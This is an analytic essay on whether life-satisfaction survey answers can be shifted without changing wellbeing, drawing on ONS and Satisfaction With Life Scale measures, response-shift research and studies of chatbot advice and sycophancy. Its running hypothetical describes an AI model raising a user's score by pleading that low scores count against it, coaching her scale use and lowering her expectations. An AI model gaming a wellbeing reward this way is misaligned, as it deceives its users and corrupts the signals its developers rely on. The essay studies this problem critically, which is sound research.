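# Whether a life-satisfaction report can be manipulated without changing wellbeing itself

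## Reports, evaluations and wellbeing

Life satisfaction is a person's overall view of how their life is going. Governments, economists and psychologists measure it by asking people, often with a single survey question, and use the answers to compare countries, follow a population over the years and judge whether a policy did any good. Asking people has a large advantage over inferring their wellbeing from income or health, because it lets them decide for themselves what matters in their lives. Its weakness is that giving an answer is a behaviour, so anyone who wants higher numbers can either improve people's lives or look for an easier way to get them to choose a higher number.

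A *report* is the answer a person gives to a life-satisfaction question, such as a number from 0 to 10. An *evaluation* is the person's own judgement of how their life is going. *Wellbeing* is what is ultimately good for the person. In everyday speech, "She's happy with her life" can mean any of these. Someone can have a firm view of their life without reporting it, or can report a number chosen to please the interviewer. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's evaluation can also differ from their wellbeing.

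### The survey questions

The standard question in Britain comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which has used it in its Annual Population Survey since April 2011. According to ONS's *Personal well-being user guide*, the question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays", and people answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". Interviewers tell people beforehand that there are no right or wrong answers. ONS classes scores of 0 to 4 as low, 5 and 6 as medium, 7 and 8 as high, and 9 and 10 as very high.

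ONS classes its life-satisfaction question as "evaluative", meaning that it asks people to make a cognitive assessment of their life as a whole. Separate questions ask how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday, and whether the things they do seem worthwhile. ONS therefore already distinguishes between judging a life and feeling good in it. It also recognises that answers depend partly on how the survey is conducted. People give more positive answers on the telephone than face to face, and ONS puts the questions near the start of the interview so that later ones, such as those about employment, do not influence the answers.

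Psychologists often prefer a longer instrument, the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener, Robert Emmons, Randy Larsen and Sharon Griffin published in 1985. It takes about a minute and, according to the University of Illinois' page on the *Satisfaction With Life Scale*, measures "global cognitive judgments of satisfaction with one's life". On the form, the *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), people rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with five statements: that their life is in most ways close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have so far got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it over. Totals run from 5 to 35, where 20 is neutral and 31 or more is "extremely satisfied".

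Asking people to rate five statements gives a steadier result than asking them to rate one, but the ratings are still self-reports. Different things can also change the rating of each statement. A person who gives up an ideal will agree more readily that her life is close to her ideal, even if nothing else in her life has changed.

### What wellbeing consists in

A researcher who infers wellbeing from a survey assumes that the report reflects the respondent's evaluation of their life, and that this evaluation reflects their wellbeing. How well it does so depends on what wellbeing is. Three of the four main theories come from a classification that the philosopher Derek Parfit made influential in 1984, and some philosophers add life satisfaction as a fourth.

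- Life-satisfaction theory: wellbeing consists in the person's favourable evaluation of their own life.
- Hedonism: wellbeing consists in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.
- Desire theory: wellbeing consists in the person's desires being met.
- Objective-list theory: wellbeing consists in several goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that are good for a person whether or not they think so.

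X *constitutes* Y if having X is what having Y consists in, whereas X *causes* Y if X brings about Y as something distinct from itself. In football, a striker's kick causes a goal, but the ball's crossing the line constitutes one, because under the rules that is all a goal is. A kick can fail to produce a goal, and a goal can come off a defender's knee without any kick, but the ball cannot fairly cross the line without a goal being scored.

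People disagree about whether friendship is part of wellbeing or only a means to it. An objective-list theorist who has friendship on the list thinks a good friendship is itself part of what makes a life go well. A hedonist thinks friendship matters only because it brings pleasure and eases loneliness, so a friendship that did neither would add nothing. Both would advise you to look after your friends. Their advice differs only in unusual cases where someone can have the friendship or the pleasure without the other, and attempts to raise a survey score produce many such cases.

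If evaluation constitutes wellbeing, raising a person's evaluation also raises their wellbeing, provided the evaluation is of the kind that counts (some defenders of the theory add conditions on this). If evaluation is only a cause or sign of wellbeing, it can rise while wellbeing stays the same. The report itself is not part of wellbeing on any of the four theories, but making it can still affect wellbeing. A woman who writes down a high number may feel pleased with herself for the rest of the afternoon, and hedonists count that pleasure toward her wellbeing. So an influence is *report-only*, meaning that it changes the report but not the person's wellbeing, only if it also has no side effects of this sort.

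### Ana's score

Ana uses an AI assistant. The company behind it sends her the ONS question in March, and she answers 5. In June it sends the question again and she answers 8, moving from ONS's medium band to its high one. Between the two surveys she used the assistant most days, for letters, recipes and, increasingly, talking about her life. She has a decent job, though not the one she hoped for, and she fell out with a close friend last year. Suppose nothing else of note happened to her, so that without the assistant she would have answered 5 again and been exactly as well off as before. The assistant could have raised her score in at least five ways.

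1. Answer editing. The assistant told her that low scores count against it. Ana still privately thinks that 5 is about right, but she doesn't want to make trouble for it, and she enters 8.
2. Rescaling. The assistant told her that most people use 8 for an ordinary life. She thinks of her life just as she did in March, as ordinary. In March she wrote 5 for that and now she writes 8.
3. Changed standards. Over the three months the assistant led her to expect less. She no longer holds her life up against the job she hoped for or the friend she lost, and she sincerely judges the same life to be better.
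4. Mood lift. The assistant cheered her up for an hour before the June survey. She felt good and judged her life from that feeling. By supper the feeling had gone.
5. Changed life. The assistant helped her write to her friend. The two of them are speaking again, they meet most Sundays, and she judges her life to be going better because of it.

The company's spreadsheet contains the same two numbers in all five cases, but the cases differ in what else changes. With answer editing and rescaling, Ana's evaluation of her life stays the same. Changed standards alter her evaluation lastingly and the mood lift alters it for an hour, but her job and friendships stay the same. Her circumstances improve only in the changed life case.

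Whether an influence is manipulative and whether it leaves wellbeing unchanged are separate questions, even if the answers often coincide, so it would be a mistake to sort the five cases by how underhand they sound. The remark about most people using 8 might be true, and meant to help her read the scale as others do. Lowering one's expectations can be a defeat, but a sensible friend would also recommend it to someone who is making himself miserable over a career that was never going to happen. The assistant that cheered Ana up did a kind thing, whatever effect it had on the survey.

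### Why developers need an answer

All this matters more because some systems are trained on scores like Ana's. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, get much of their manner from preference training, in which raters compare candidate replies and the model is adjusted to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), accept that this works when success is immediately visible, as with working code. They think it fails when people bring a chatbot their relationships and hard decisions, because the reply someone wants to hear is often not the one that serves them best. They propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term wellbeing instead of approval in the next turn.

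Anderson and colleagues suggest opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, which developers would use first for evaluation and then, "where validated", as training signals. They name the Satisfaction With Life Scale among the instruments that could support study-level evaluation, along with outcomes specific to the decision the user was facing. This is more cautious than rewarding a model whenever one user's score goes up, which they do not propose. Still, once follow-up answers feed into training, the model is rewarded for whatever improves those answers, whether or not it improves the user's wellbeing.

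Much therefore depends on the phrase "where validated". Validating an answer as a measure of wellbeing means checking it against wellbeing, and each of the four theories gives a different thing to check it against. Anderson and colleagues deliberately avoid choosing a theory. They use "wellbeing" broadly, for how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes. This is reasonable for a paper that has to persuade both engineers and psychologists, but it leaves the paper with no way to decide whether an assistant that lowered Ana's expectations has done well by her.

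Anderson and colleagues address the objection that long-term measures are too noisy, too sparse and too intrusive to train on. They reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. That seems a fair answer to the worry about noise, which raises some scores, lowers others and mostly averages out with enough users. But if training favours any remark that raises the answers, such as the one about what most people mean by 8, the error goes in the same direction for everybody, and more data only makes the result look more reliable. Delaying the survey also helps less than one might hope. Waiting three weeks deals with the mood lift if the assistant has no chance to cheer the user up again just before the survey, but Ana's assistant had that chance. Rescaling and changed standards can easily last three weeks. Anderson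 and colleagues want training to put explicit bounds on manipulation, but the assumptions a developer would need in order to penalise it are themselves a problem.

The evidence that current chatbots fall short comes largely from two sets of experiments. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. For the conversations about problems, the researchers used eight versions of the set-up, varying whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it had personal details about the participant. About 95%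 of participants came back two to three weeks later.

Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. The personal-problem group's wellbeing did not improve relative to the hobby group's. It was slightly lower right after the chat (by 0.09 on the study's pooled score, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15), and the gap had closed by the follow-up. People did a little better when the model had personal details than when it had none, but no better than the hobby group. People who reported following advice showed larger gains, but this held at least as strongly for advice about hobbies, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that it is a correlation. One explanation they offer, which amounts to answer editing, is that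 some participants report both more advice-following and more wellbeing because they believe the study expects it.

The trial found no lasting difference in reports between people who got personal advice from a chatbot and a control group who had a pleasant chat with one. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show what either kind of conversation does compared with nothing. Its "wellbeing" measure is a single score that the researchers extracted from ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, physical symptoms and other topics. These include the ONS questions, although ONS advises against combining even its own four. If reports can rise without wellbeing rising, they can also stay flat while something good happens, and two or three weeks is not long for a repaired friendship to affect questionnaire answers.

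Advice-following is also self-reported. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured behaviour instead. Participants made a donation decision with real stakes after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations were much the same in all three groups. A single donation is very different from a change of job, so this does not overturn the 75.6% figure, but it is a reason not to treat that figure as a measure of what people did.

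The other set of experiments concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them without good grounds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The paper also reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most lifelike, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that was either sycophantic or not.

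Participants who used the sycophantic version came out more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, by about half a point. Both effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. According to the preprint, one version of the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and "morally unacceptable". The gap between the two is solid, but because the experiment had no neutral adviser, it is not clear how much of the gap comes from the flattery. Cheng and colleagues did find that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often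 as leading commercial systems do.

They measured judgements and intentions, not life satisfaction. Suppose Ana takes the quarrel with her friend to an assistant like the sycophantic one. She comes away surer that she was right, less likely to write the letter, and with a better opinion of the assistant. If the same conversations also leave her more content with her life, her June score goes up while the friendship stays broken. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it did, a company that looked only at the score would count it as a success.

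When the company rewards Ana for reporting a life satisfaction of 8, it needs to know whether it is paying for answer editing, rescaling, changed standards, a mood lift or a changed life. Which of these leave her wellbeing unchanged?

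## Changing the answer without changing the evaluation

Answer editing and rescaling are the most likely cases of report-only influence, because neither changes what Ana thinks of her life. Knowing what people do between reading the question and choosing a number helps explain how both work.

### From question to number

Schwarz and Strack set out a model of that process in their 1999 handbook chapter, *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*. In their view, people form a judgement on the spot when a researcher asks, rather than recalling a satisfaction level they already have in mind. They form it roughly as follows.

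1. Consult mood. Judging a whole life is hard work, and how one feels at the moment is an easy substitute. Someone whose mood seems informative takes it as the judgement and skips to step 5.
2. Retrieve information. If the mood is faint, or the person has a reason to discount it, or the question concerns a single area such as housing, they call facts about their life to mind. They stop once they feel sure enough to answer, so whatever comes to mind easily counts for most. Some of it is there by accident, and some, such as an illness or a divorce, is there all the time.
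3. Build a picture of "my life now", and a standard to hold it against. The standard can be the person's own past, what they expected, what might have been, or how other people are doing.
4. Evaluate the picture against the standard.
5. Edit the private judgement, if there is a social reason to.
6. Report it, by fitting it to the answers on the form.

Recalling the same event can raise or lower a life-satisfaction report, depending on whether people count it as part of their present life or compare their present life with it. In a 1985 experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe, people recalled three good or three bad events and then rated their lives from 1 to 11. Those who recalled recent events averaged 8.9 after good ones and 7.1 after bad ones. Those who recalled events at least five years old averaged 7.5 after good ones and 8.5 after bad ones. An old misfortune makes the present look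 better by comparison.

People are not very aware of the standards they use to judge their lives. When Ross, Eyman and Kishchuk asked Canadian adults how they had arrived at their answers, current feelings made up 41 to 53% of the reasons they gave, and comparisons with other people only 5 to 13%. Yet in laboratory experiments, such comparisons reliably change people's answers.

Each of Ana's five cases enters the model at a different point. The mood lift works when she consults her mood. A changed life gives her a friendship to include in her picture of her life, if it comes to mind, and changed standards alter what she compares that picture with. All three change her private judgement. With answer editing and rescaling, she reaches the same judgement she would have reached in March, and the change comes when she turns it into an answer.

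### Answer editing

If people edit their answers for an audience, they should report higher wellbeing when they have one. Smith (1979), whose meta-analysis Schwarz and Strack cite, found that people do report higher wellbeing in face-to-face interviews than in postal surveys. By itself this is weak evidence of editing, because the interviewer's company might cheer people up and so raise their private judgement too.

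In a more telling experiment by Strack and colleagues (1990), participants again reported higher wellbeing to an interviewer than on a questionnaire they filled in themselves. The gap was wider when the interviewer was of the opposite sex, and there was none when the interviewer was severely disabled. Schwarz and Strack think people hesitated to tell someone in an unfortunate condition how great their own lives were. One may object to this assumption about disabled people's lives, but participants seem to have made it, and the experiment doesn't depend on whether they were right.

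The researchers also had the disabled man sit in the room and fill in his own questionnaire as another participant. People did not have to tell him their answers, and they reported higher wellbeing, presumably because they compared themselves with him. If the comparison had the same effect on people he interviewed, they privately thought better of their lives but did not tell him. Editing can therefore lower an answer as well as raise it, so a researcher cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every face-to-face score.

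Schwarz and Strack give the direction of these differences but not their size. They do report that people's general tendency to present themselves favourably correlates at about 0.20 with their wellbeing reports, which would account for about 4% of the variation. They conclude that editing depends more on the interview situation than on the kind of person answering. This is a problem for Ana's survey, because her assistant can change her situation much more than her personality.

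Scores can differ between survey modes for reasons other than editing. On Schwarz and Strack's account, the pressure to give a presentable answer is strongest face to face, weaker on the telephone, and weakest on a confidential form. ONS finds more positive answers on the telephone than face to face, the opposite of what this account predicts. Perhaps the people who answer by telephone differ from those who answer at home, or perhaps people find it easier to be cheerful on the telephone than in person. Either way, a gap between modes shows that something other than people's lives is affecting the scores, but an experiment like the one with the disabled interviewer is needed to show that the cause is editing.

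Ana may report a higher score than she believes is right, even though she fills in her form alone and so ought to be among the people least inclined to edit their answers. The assistant has told her that low scores count against it, and she would rather not hurt it. People sometimes give a mediocre taxi driver five stars for the same reason.

Editing is easy to undo in principle, because the person still has the judgement she did not report. If a researcher unconnected to the company asked Ana the same question, and credibly promised that the company would never see her answer, she would have no reason to write 8. This requires only that she had a private judgement when she answered, even if she had not held it for years.

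### Rescaling

A confidential survey would not catch rescaling, because someone who rescales is answering honestly. *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues* (2013), from the US National Academies, takes the standard example from Peter Ubel and colleagues. A woman with chronic pain rates it 7 out of 10 on average. Then she has kidney stones, which hurt far more. Afterwards she rates her chronic pain 5, although it has not changed, because the top of her scale now stands for worse pain than before. Ubel made the case up to illustrate the idea, so it is not evidence of how often rescaling happens.

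Life-satisfaction scales leave room for something similar. The ONS question labels only 0 and 10, so people must decide for themselves what a 5 or an 8 means. In *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, DeJonge, Veenhoven and colleagues (2015) compared two 2008 surveys of the Dutch population. One offered four answers, from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied", and the other offered five, from "extraordinarily satisfied" to "not very satisfied". When the researchers stretched both sets of answers to a common range in the usual way, the mean was 5.9 in one survey and 8.2 in the other.

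Both samples were representative, so the Dutch cannot have been 2.3 points more satisfied in one than in the other. That gap is most of Ana's 3 points. Some of it comes from the stretching, which treats the options as evenly spaced whatever their labels mean, so the gap doesn't measure how far a person's own reading of a fixed scale can drift. But it does show that a number means little unless we know what the respondent took the options to stand for.

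People also treat a scale as a source of information. In another experiment from Schwarz and Strack's chapter, researchers asked how much television people watched each day. Some chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", others from a list that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to more than four and a half. Nobody with the low list reported watching more than two and a half hours, while about 30% of those with the high list did. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was normal, which would have led those with the low list to think they watched more than most. They were also less satisfied with the variety of their leisure, although they reported watching less.

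This complicates the description of Ana's rescaling. She might take the assistant's remark about 8 purely as a note on usage, as one might learn that "quite good" is faint praise in Britain. But she might also conclude that most people are more content with ordinary lives than she is, and start to wonder why. In that case the remark would have changed her standard as well as her number. Rescaling by definition leaves the evaluation unchanged, but whether a given remark produces only rescaling is an empirical question.

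Researchers have several ways of looking for such changes, and they test different things. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) write in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* that statistical work on these data normally assumes that people use the scale linearly, so that each step is worth the same, and that one person's 7 is comparable with another's. They offer long interviews, in which people talk through how they reach their answers, as evidence against taking the scales at face value. Comparing Ana's answers from March and June requires a further assumption, that she used the scale the same way both times.

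Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, found experimentally that people's use of response scales departs only mildly from linearity, meaning equal steps between the numbers. They also recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. In the 2025 version, they reported that the signs of the estimates were remarkably robust, so factors associated with higher wellbeing nearly always remained so. The relative sizes of effects were unreliable even under these mild departures. As far as the spacing of the numbers goes, a developer could thus be fairly confident that a feature which raised scores had not actually lowered wellbeing, but much less confident that helping people with letters did twice as much good as cheering them up. These results don't apply to rescaling over time, since the steps can be even in both March and June while the same number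 stands for a different level of wellbeing.

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) deals with differences between people in how they use rating scales. It adds calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everybody, so any difference in the ratings must come from scale use. Ana could be asked such questions in both surveys. If her ratings of unchanging things rose along with her life satisfaction, that would point to rescaling. If they didn't, she might still have rescaled, because the remark about ordinary lives might affect only the question about lives.

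One way to check whether people's use of the scale has changed over time is to compare the satisfaction they reported with the satisfaction they remember. According to a commenter in *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Prati and Senik (2020) did this with a German panel survey that recorded people's satisfaction each year and asked which of nine pictures of possible paths, such as flat, rising, or rising and then falling, best matched their lives. If the remembered and reported paths agree, people have probably used the scale the same way throughout. If they disagree, either people's use of the scale may have changed or their memory may be wrong. The commenter reviewed the evidence in a doctoral thesis, concluded that scores can probably be compared over time, and cites this study in support.

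Behaviour can be used to check for this without relying on memory. Suppose people are getting happier but also scoring themselves more strictly, so their scores stay flat. Someone who reports a 4 today would then be better off than someone who reported a 4 decades ago, and should be less inclined to take drastic steps. The link between low scores and big life decisions should therefore weaken. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a post on the same forum, applies this test and reaches the conclusion in its title. The test also assumes that unhappy people are as free to act as they were in the past. If leaving a marriage or a job has become easier, the link could stay strong even though the scale had stretched.

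Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are they really that happy*, tested whether people with chronic illnesses only seem happy because the numbers on the scale have come to mean something different to them. They used a new method to compare the judgements of patients who had lung disease or diabetes with those of people who had neither, and ruled out this recalibration as the explanation. This is some of the better evidence for trusting self-reports after a great change in circumstances. But the patients had lived with an illness, and nobody had coached them on what an 8 means.

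### Response shift

Health researchers face this problem because patients with life-threatening illnesses sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. Their term for it is *response shift*, a change over time in what a person's self-rating means. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although they said in interviews that the course had helped them. Howard attributed this to a change in their internal standard for dogmatism. People who have learned to recognize dogmatism may notice more of it in themselves.

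Howard's remedy was the *then-test*. After the course, people rate themselves as they are now and, in the same sitting, as they were before it. Both ratings presumably use the same standard, so the difference between them should measure the course's effect. The difference between the original "before" rating and the new one should measure how far the standard moved.

In 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz gave the definition that most of the field has used since, with three kinds of response shift.

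- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard of measurement. Vanier and colleagues use a back pain that goes from 5 to 3 after a bout of renal colic.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of the thing count. After a car crash, good relationships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability does.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person takes the thing to be. Someone who has had depression may come to count exhaustion as part of mental health, having thought of it before as physical.

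*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, 130 of which (87%) detected some response shift. But the studies tested 4,868 possible effects, and only 16% of these showed response shift. The 16% is the better guide to how common response shift is. With about 32 tests per study at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one detection in about four studies out of five, if the tests were independent. Still, 16% is about three times the rate expected by chance.

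The effects were mostly small. Median recalibration effects lay mainly between 0.20 and 0.30 of a standard deviation, and the medians for the other two kinds rarely exceeded 0.15. On a 0-to-10 question where people's answers had a standard deviation of 2, recalibration of that size would shift answers by about half a point. Even this may be too high, because Sawatzky and colleagues could calculate sizes for only 1,130 of the effects, and nearly half of those were detections, compared with 16% overall. But these are averages for patients whom nobody was trying to influence, so a persuasive assistant could have a larger effect on one user.

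In 2010, Ubel and colleagues proposed abandoning the term "response shift" because, as the National Academies report it, the term covers both measurement errors and real changes in wellbeing, which researchers need to keep apart. They compared the woman with kidney stones to a man who has lost the use of his legs. Over time he stops dwelling on jogging, takes up activities like wheelchair basketball, and spends more of his day in a good mood. His ratings recover and his wellbeing really has improved, although he still can't use his legs, whereas only the woman's ratings have changed. The National Academies panel agreed that for most purposes researchers want to separate these two kinds of change.

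Both are response shifts under Sprangers and Schwartz's definition because the man's priorities have changed, and this classification has some merit. One can accept that he is better off and still deny that his two ratings are comparable. Suppose a school starts counting music double, and a musical pupil's average rises by ten marks although she has done no better in any subject. The new average may be fairer, but the rise comes from the new weights and is no evidence that her work improved.

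In *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"* (2010), a reply to Ubel and his co-authors, Reeve argues for keeping the term, largely on practical grounds. Researchers know it, and it has changed how they measure quality of life over time. Reeve recommends sharpening the language and designing studies that minimise or account for the problem. This answers the proposal to drop the term but not the complaint behind it. A better-designed study can show that a patient's priorities have changed, but it cannot settle whether to count that change as an error or an improvement.

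Vanier and colleagues, writing for a working group of 26 researchers, gave the term a narrower meaning in 2021. They distinguish the *target construct*, the thing the questionnaire is supposed to measure, from the score. Response shift occurs when the observed change in the score is not fully explained by the change in the target. They write this as an inequality between two distributions:

ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables)

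If we know how much the target has changed, nothing else should help predict the change in the score. If it does help to know, for example, that the patient has since had renal colic, then something has affected the score other than through the target. On this definition, recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation are possible causes of response shift, not kinds of it. Adaptation that improves a person's quality of life, and raises the score only by doing so, no longer counts as response shift. This seems sensible, because it preserves Ubel's distinction and lets Reeve keep the term.

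The inequality alone would also count Ana's answer editing as response shift, since the assistant's plea helps to predict her 8. Vanier and colleagues classify such editing as response bias instead, because response shift requires the person to understand the question differently, and Ana's understanding of it has not changed.

In the other cases, whether a change counts as response shift depends on what the company wants to measure. If it wants to measure Ana's evaluation, rescaling is response shift but a change in her standards is not, because her evaluation has then risen with her score. If it wants to measure how pleasant her days are, and they are as pleasant as they were in March, both are response shift. The definition doesn't settle which of these the company should measure. It also depends on the assumption that what is being measured is conceptually distinct from the things that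 might disturb its measurement, which is doubtful for satisfaction, as the interviews with patients suggest.

*Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 qualitative studies of response shift, most of them based on interviews. In ten of them, the researchers inferred recalibration, but very little of what they counted resembles the kidney stone example. Patients compared themselves with others who were worse off, or with their own worst days. People with spinal cord injuries lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. In a study of stem-cell transplant patients, 15 people (54%) had revised what "good" quality of life meant to them, and some called theirs good for their age, or good considering what they had been through. A lung cancer patient reminded the interviewer of an earlier promise to "change my standards". Hardly anyone said they felt the same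 as before and had only picked a different number.

Schick-Makaroff and colleagues are cautious about this evidence. In ten of the 14 studies, the original researchers mentioned other possible explanations, including poor recall. Many patients could not put into words whether their idea of quality of life had changed. In one then-test study of cancer patients, 51 of 65 gave no sign of response shift when interviewed. When patients did explain themselves, however, the changes labelled "recalibration" were mostly changes in their standards.

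### Why satisfaction is not like pain

The kidney-stone example is persuasive because a pain is clearly different from its rating. The woman's 10 is the worst pain she can imagine, so the kidney stone lowers her rating of her old pain without making it hurt less. She can attend to the old pain and notice that it is no better than last month.

Calling a life satisfactory, by contrast, means judging that it meets some standard, so someone who adopts a different standard makes a new judgement rather than giving the old one a new number. In March Ana thought that her life fell short of what she had hoped for. After three months of being encouraged to expect less, she thinks that it measures up, so she now judges the same job and the same loss of a friend differently. The phrase "a change in the internal standard of measurement" obscures this because "standard" can mean either what a number stands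 for, as with a metre rule, or what a life ought to be like. Only the first meaning applies to pain, but both apply to satisfaction, so the phrase can refer to either rescaling or changed standards.

Some further questions would separate them, if Ana answered honestly and remembered March well.

| Question in June | Rescaling | Changed standards |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with your life? | 8 | 8 |
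| How satisfied were you in March? | 8 | 5 |
| How would you now rate the life you had in March? | 8 | 8 |
| Are you more satisfied than you were in March? | No | Yes |

The then-test works poorly here because people can easily hear a request to rate their earlier state again as the question in the third row, and then both cases give the same answer. Anchoring vignettes, another common check, have the same weakness. People rate the life of a fictional person, which never changes, so any drift in the rating must come from the rater. The National Academies think vignettes are promising for comparing countries. But if Ana has come to expect less of life, she will presumably rate the fictional person's life higher too, just as she would if she had only relabelled the scale. In a vignette study that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues include, the ratings rose and fell with no clear direction, and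 asking patients to think aloud did not reveal why.

The simplest question in the table, whether she is more satisfied than she was, may be the most useful because it has no scale for her to reinterpret. But it relies on her memory. Vanier and colleagues describe the theory that people infer their past state from their present one and a hunch about whether they have changed. If so, an assistant that kept telling Ana how far she had come could lead her to answer "yes" without changing her evaluation.

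A defender of the pain analogy can fairly point out that people often apply a standard without adopting it. A new standard changes a person's evaluation only if she adopts it as her own. A man of seventy who says he runs well for his age does not think he runs better than he did at thirty. Likewise, a transplant patient who calls her life good, considering, may think it is much worse than it was before her illness. She would then be answering a different question from the one she answered before, and her number would have changed while her overall evaluation stayed the same. That is much closer to the kidney stone case than to Ana's lowered hopes.

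The analogy also treats pain as somewhat simpler than it is. In a footnote to the kidney-stone case, the National Academies acknowledge that having experienced something worse might help the woman cope with her chronic pain and feel less distressed by it. Her rating of 5 might then accurately reflect how much she suffers from the pain, though not how intense it is.

To find out whether someone has adopted a standard as her own, we have to look beyond the survey. In the transplant study, 16 patients (57%) said that different things now mattered to them. Work, money and a tidy house mattered less, and family, friends and an hour in the garden mattered more. These patients plainly changed more than how they fill in forms. If Ana has stopped looking at job adverts and no longer lies awake over the quarrel, her 8 reflects changed standards. If she still does both, and has merely learned that 8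 is what people write, the assistant has changed only her answer.

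## Whether a settled evaluation lies behind the answer

Answer editing and rescaling are report-only influences only if Ana already has an evaluation that the assistant leaves unchanged. Schwarz and Strack doubt that people have such settled evaluations. One could argue from this doubt that report-only influence does not exist.

1. An influence can be report-only only if the person has an evaluation that stays fixed while the report moves.
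2. People form the evaluation only when somebody asks for it.
3. So nothing stays fixed, and no influence is report-only.

If this is right, the assistant can't have pushed Ana's answer away from what she really thought, because she had no view on the question until the survey arrived.

### Question order, weather and politics

The best-known evidence for the second premise is an experiment by Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), who asked students how satisfied they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12 when the life question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in life satisfaction associated with dating, about 1% in the first case and 44% in the second. Schwarz and Strack think the dating question brought to mind something that students would otherwise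 have left out. In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai found a similar effect with marriage. Marital and life satisfaction correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when it came second. When the researchers also asked about work and leisure beforehand, the correlation was only 0.46, as one would expect if people then had more than their marriage in mind.

In both experiments, the researchers also told some people that two questions about their wellbeing were coming, and then asked about dating or marriage first. The correlations dropped to 0.15 for dating and 0.18 for marriage. People who had just described their marriages seem to have taken the next question to be about the rest of their lives. Asking people outright about other aspects of life, "aside from your marriage", gave a similar correlation of 0.20.

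Here the researchers changed which question people thought they were answering, so the answers could change without anyone thinking better or worse of their life. Something similar happened when Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991) asked people how happy and how satisfied they were. When the two questions seemed to come from different researchers, happiness averaged 8.0 and satisfaction 8.2, and the answers correlated at 0.96. When both seemed to come from one researcher, happiness averaged 8.2 but satisfaction 7.4, and the correlation fell to 0.75. Presumably people assumed that a researcher who asked both questions must mean different things by them. This seems very unlikely to have made anyone less satisfied with life. So the chapter that most supports the second premise also contains some good examples of report-only influence.

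The evidence about mood comes from *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In one experiment, 61 undergraduates described a happy or sad event from their recent past before judging their lives. In the other, an assistant telephoned 84 people. According to Simonsohn's *Rain & Happiness* (2015), she called University of Illinois students either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or on two rainy days. At the start of the call, she said nothing about the weather, mentioned it in passing, or said that the study was about it. When she said nothing, people rated their lives at 6.57 out of 10 on the sunny days and 4.86 on the rainy ones. When she drew their attention to the weather, the difference disappeared. This fits the first step of Schwarz and Strack's model, in which people consult their mood.

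The third body of evidence is much larger. From January 2008 Gallup telephoned 1,000 Americans a day and asked them to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) used these data to track Americans' ratings through the crash and found that the biggest movements had nothing to do with it. On 6 April 2009 the average jumped by an amount that, going by the differences between rich and poor countries, would have required income per head to more than double. Deaton found nothing in that day's news to explain the jump, which was caused by a change to the questionnaire. Gallup had been asking political questions just before the ladder, and on that day, according to Gallup, it began putting a question about personal life satisfaction between them.

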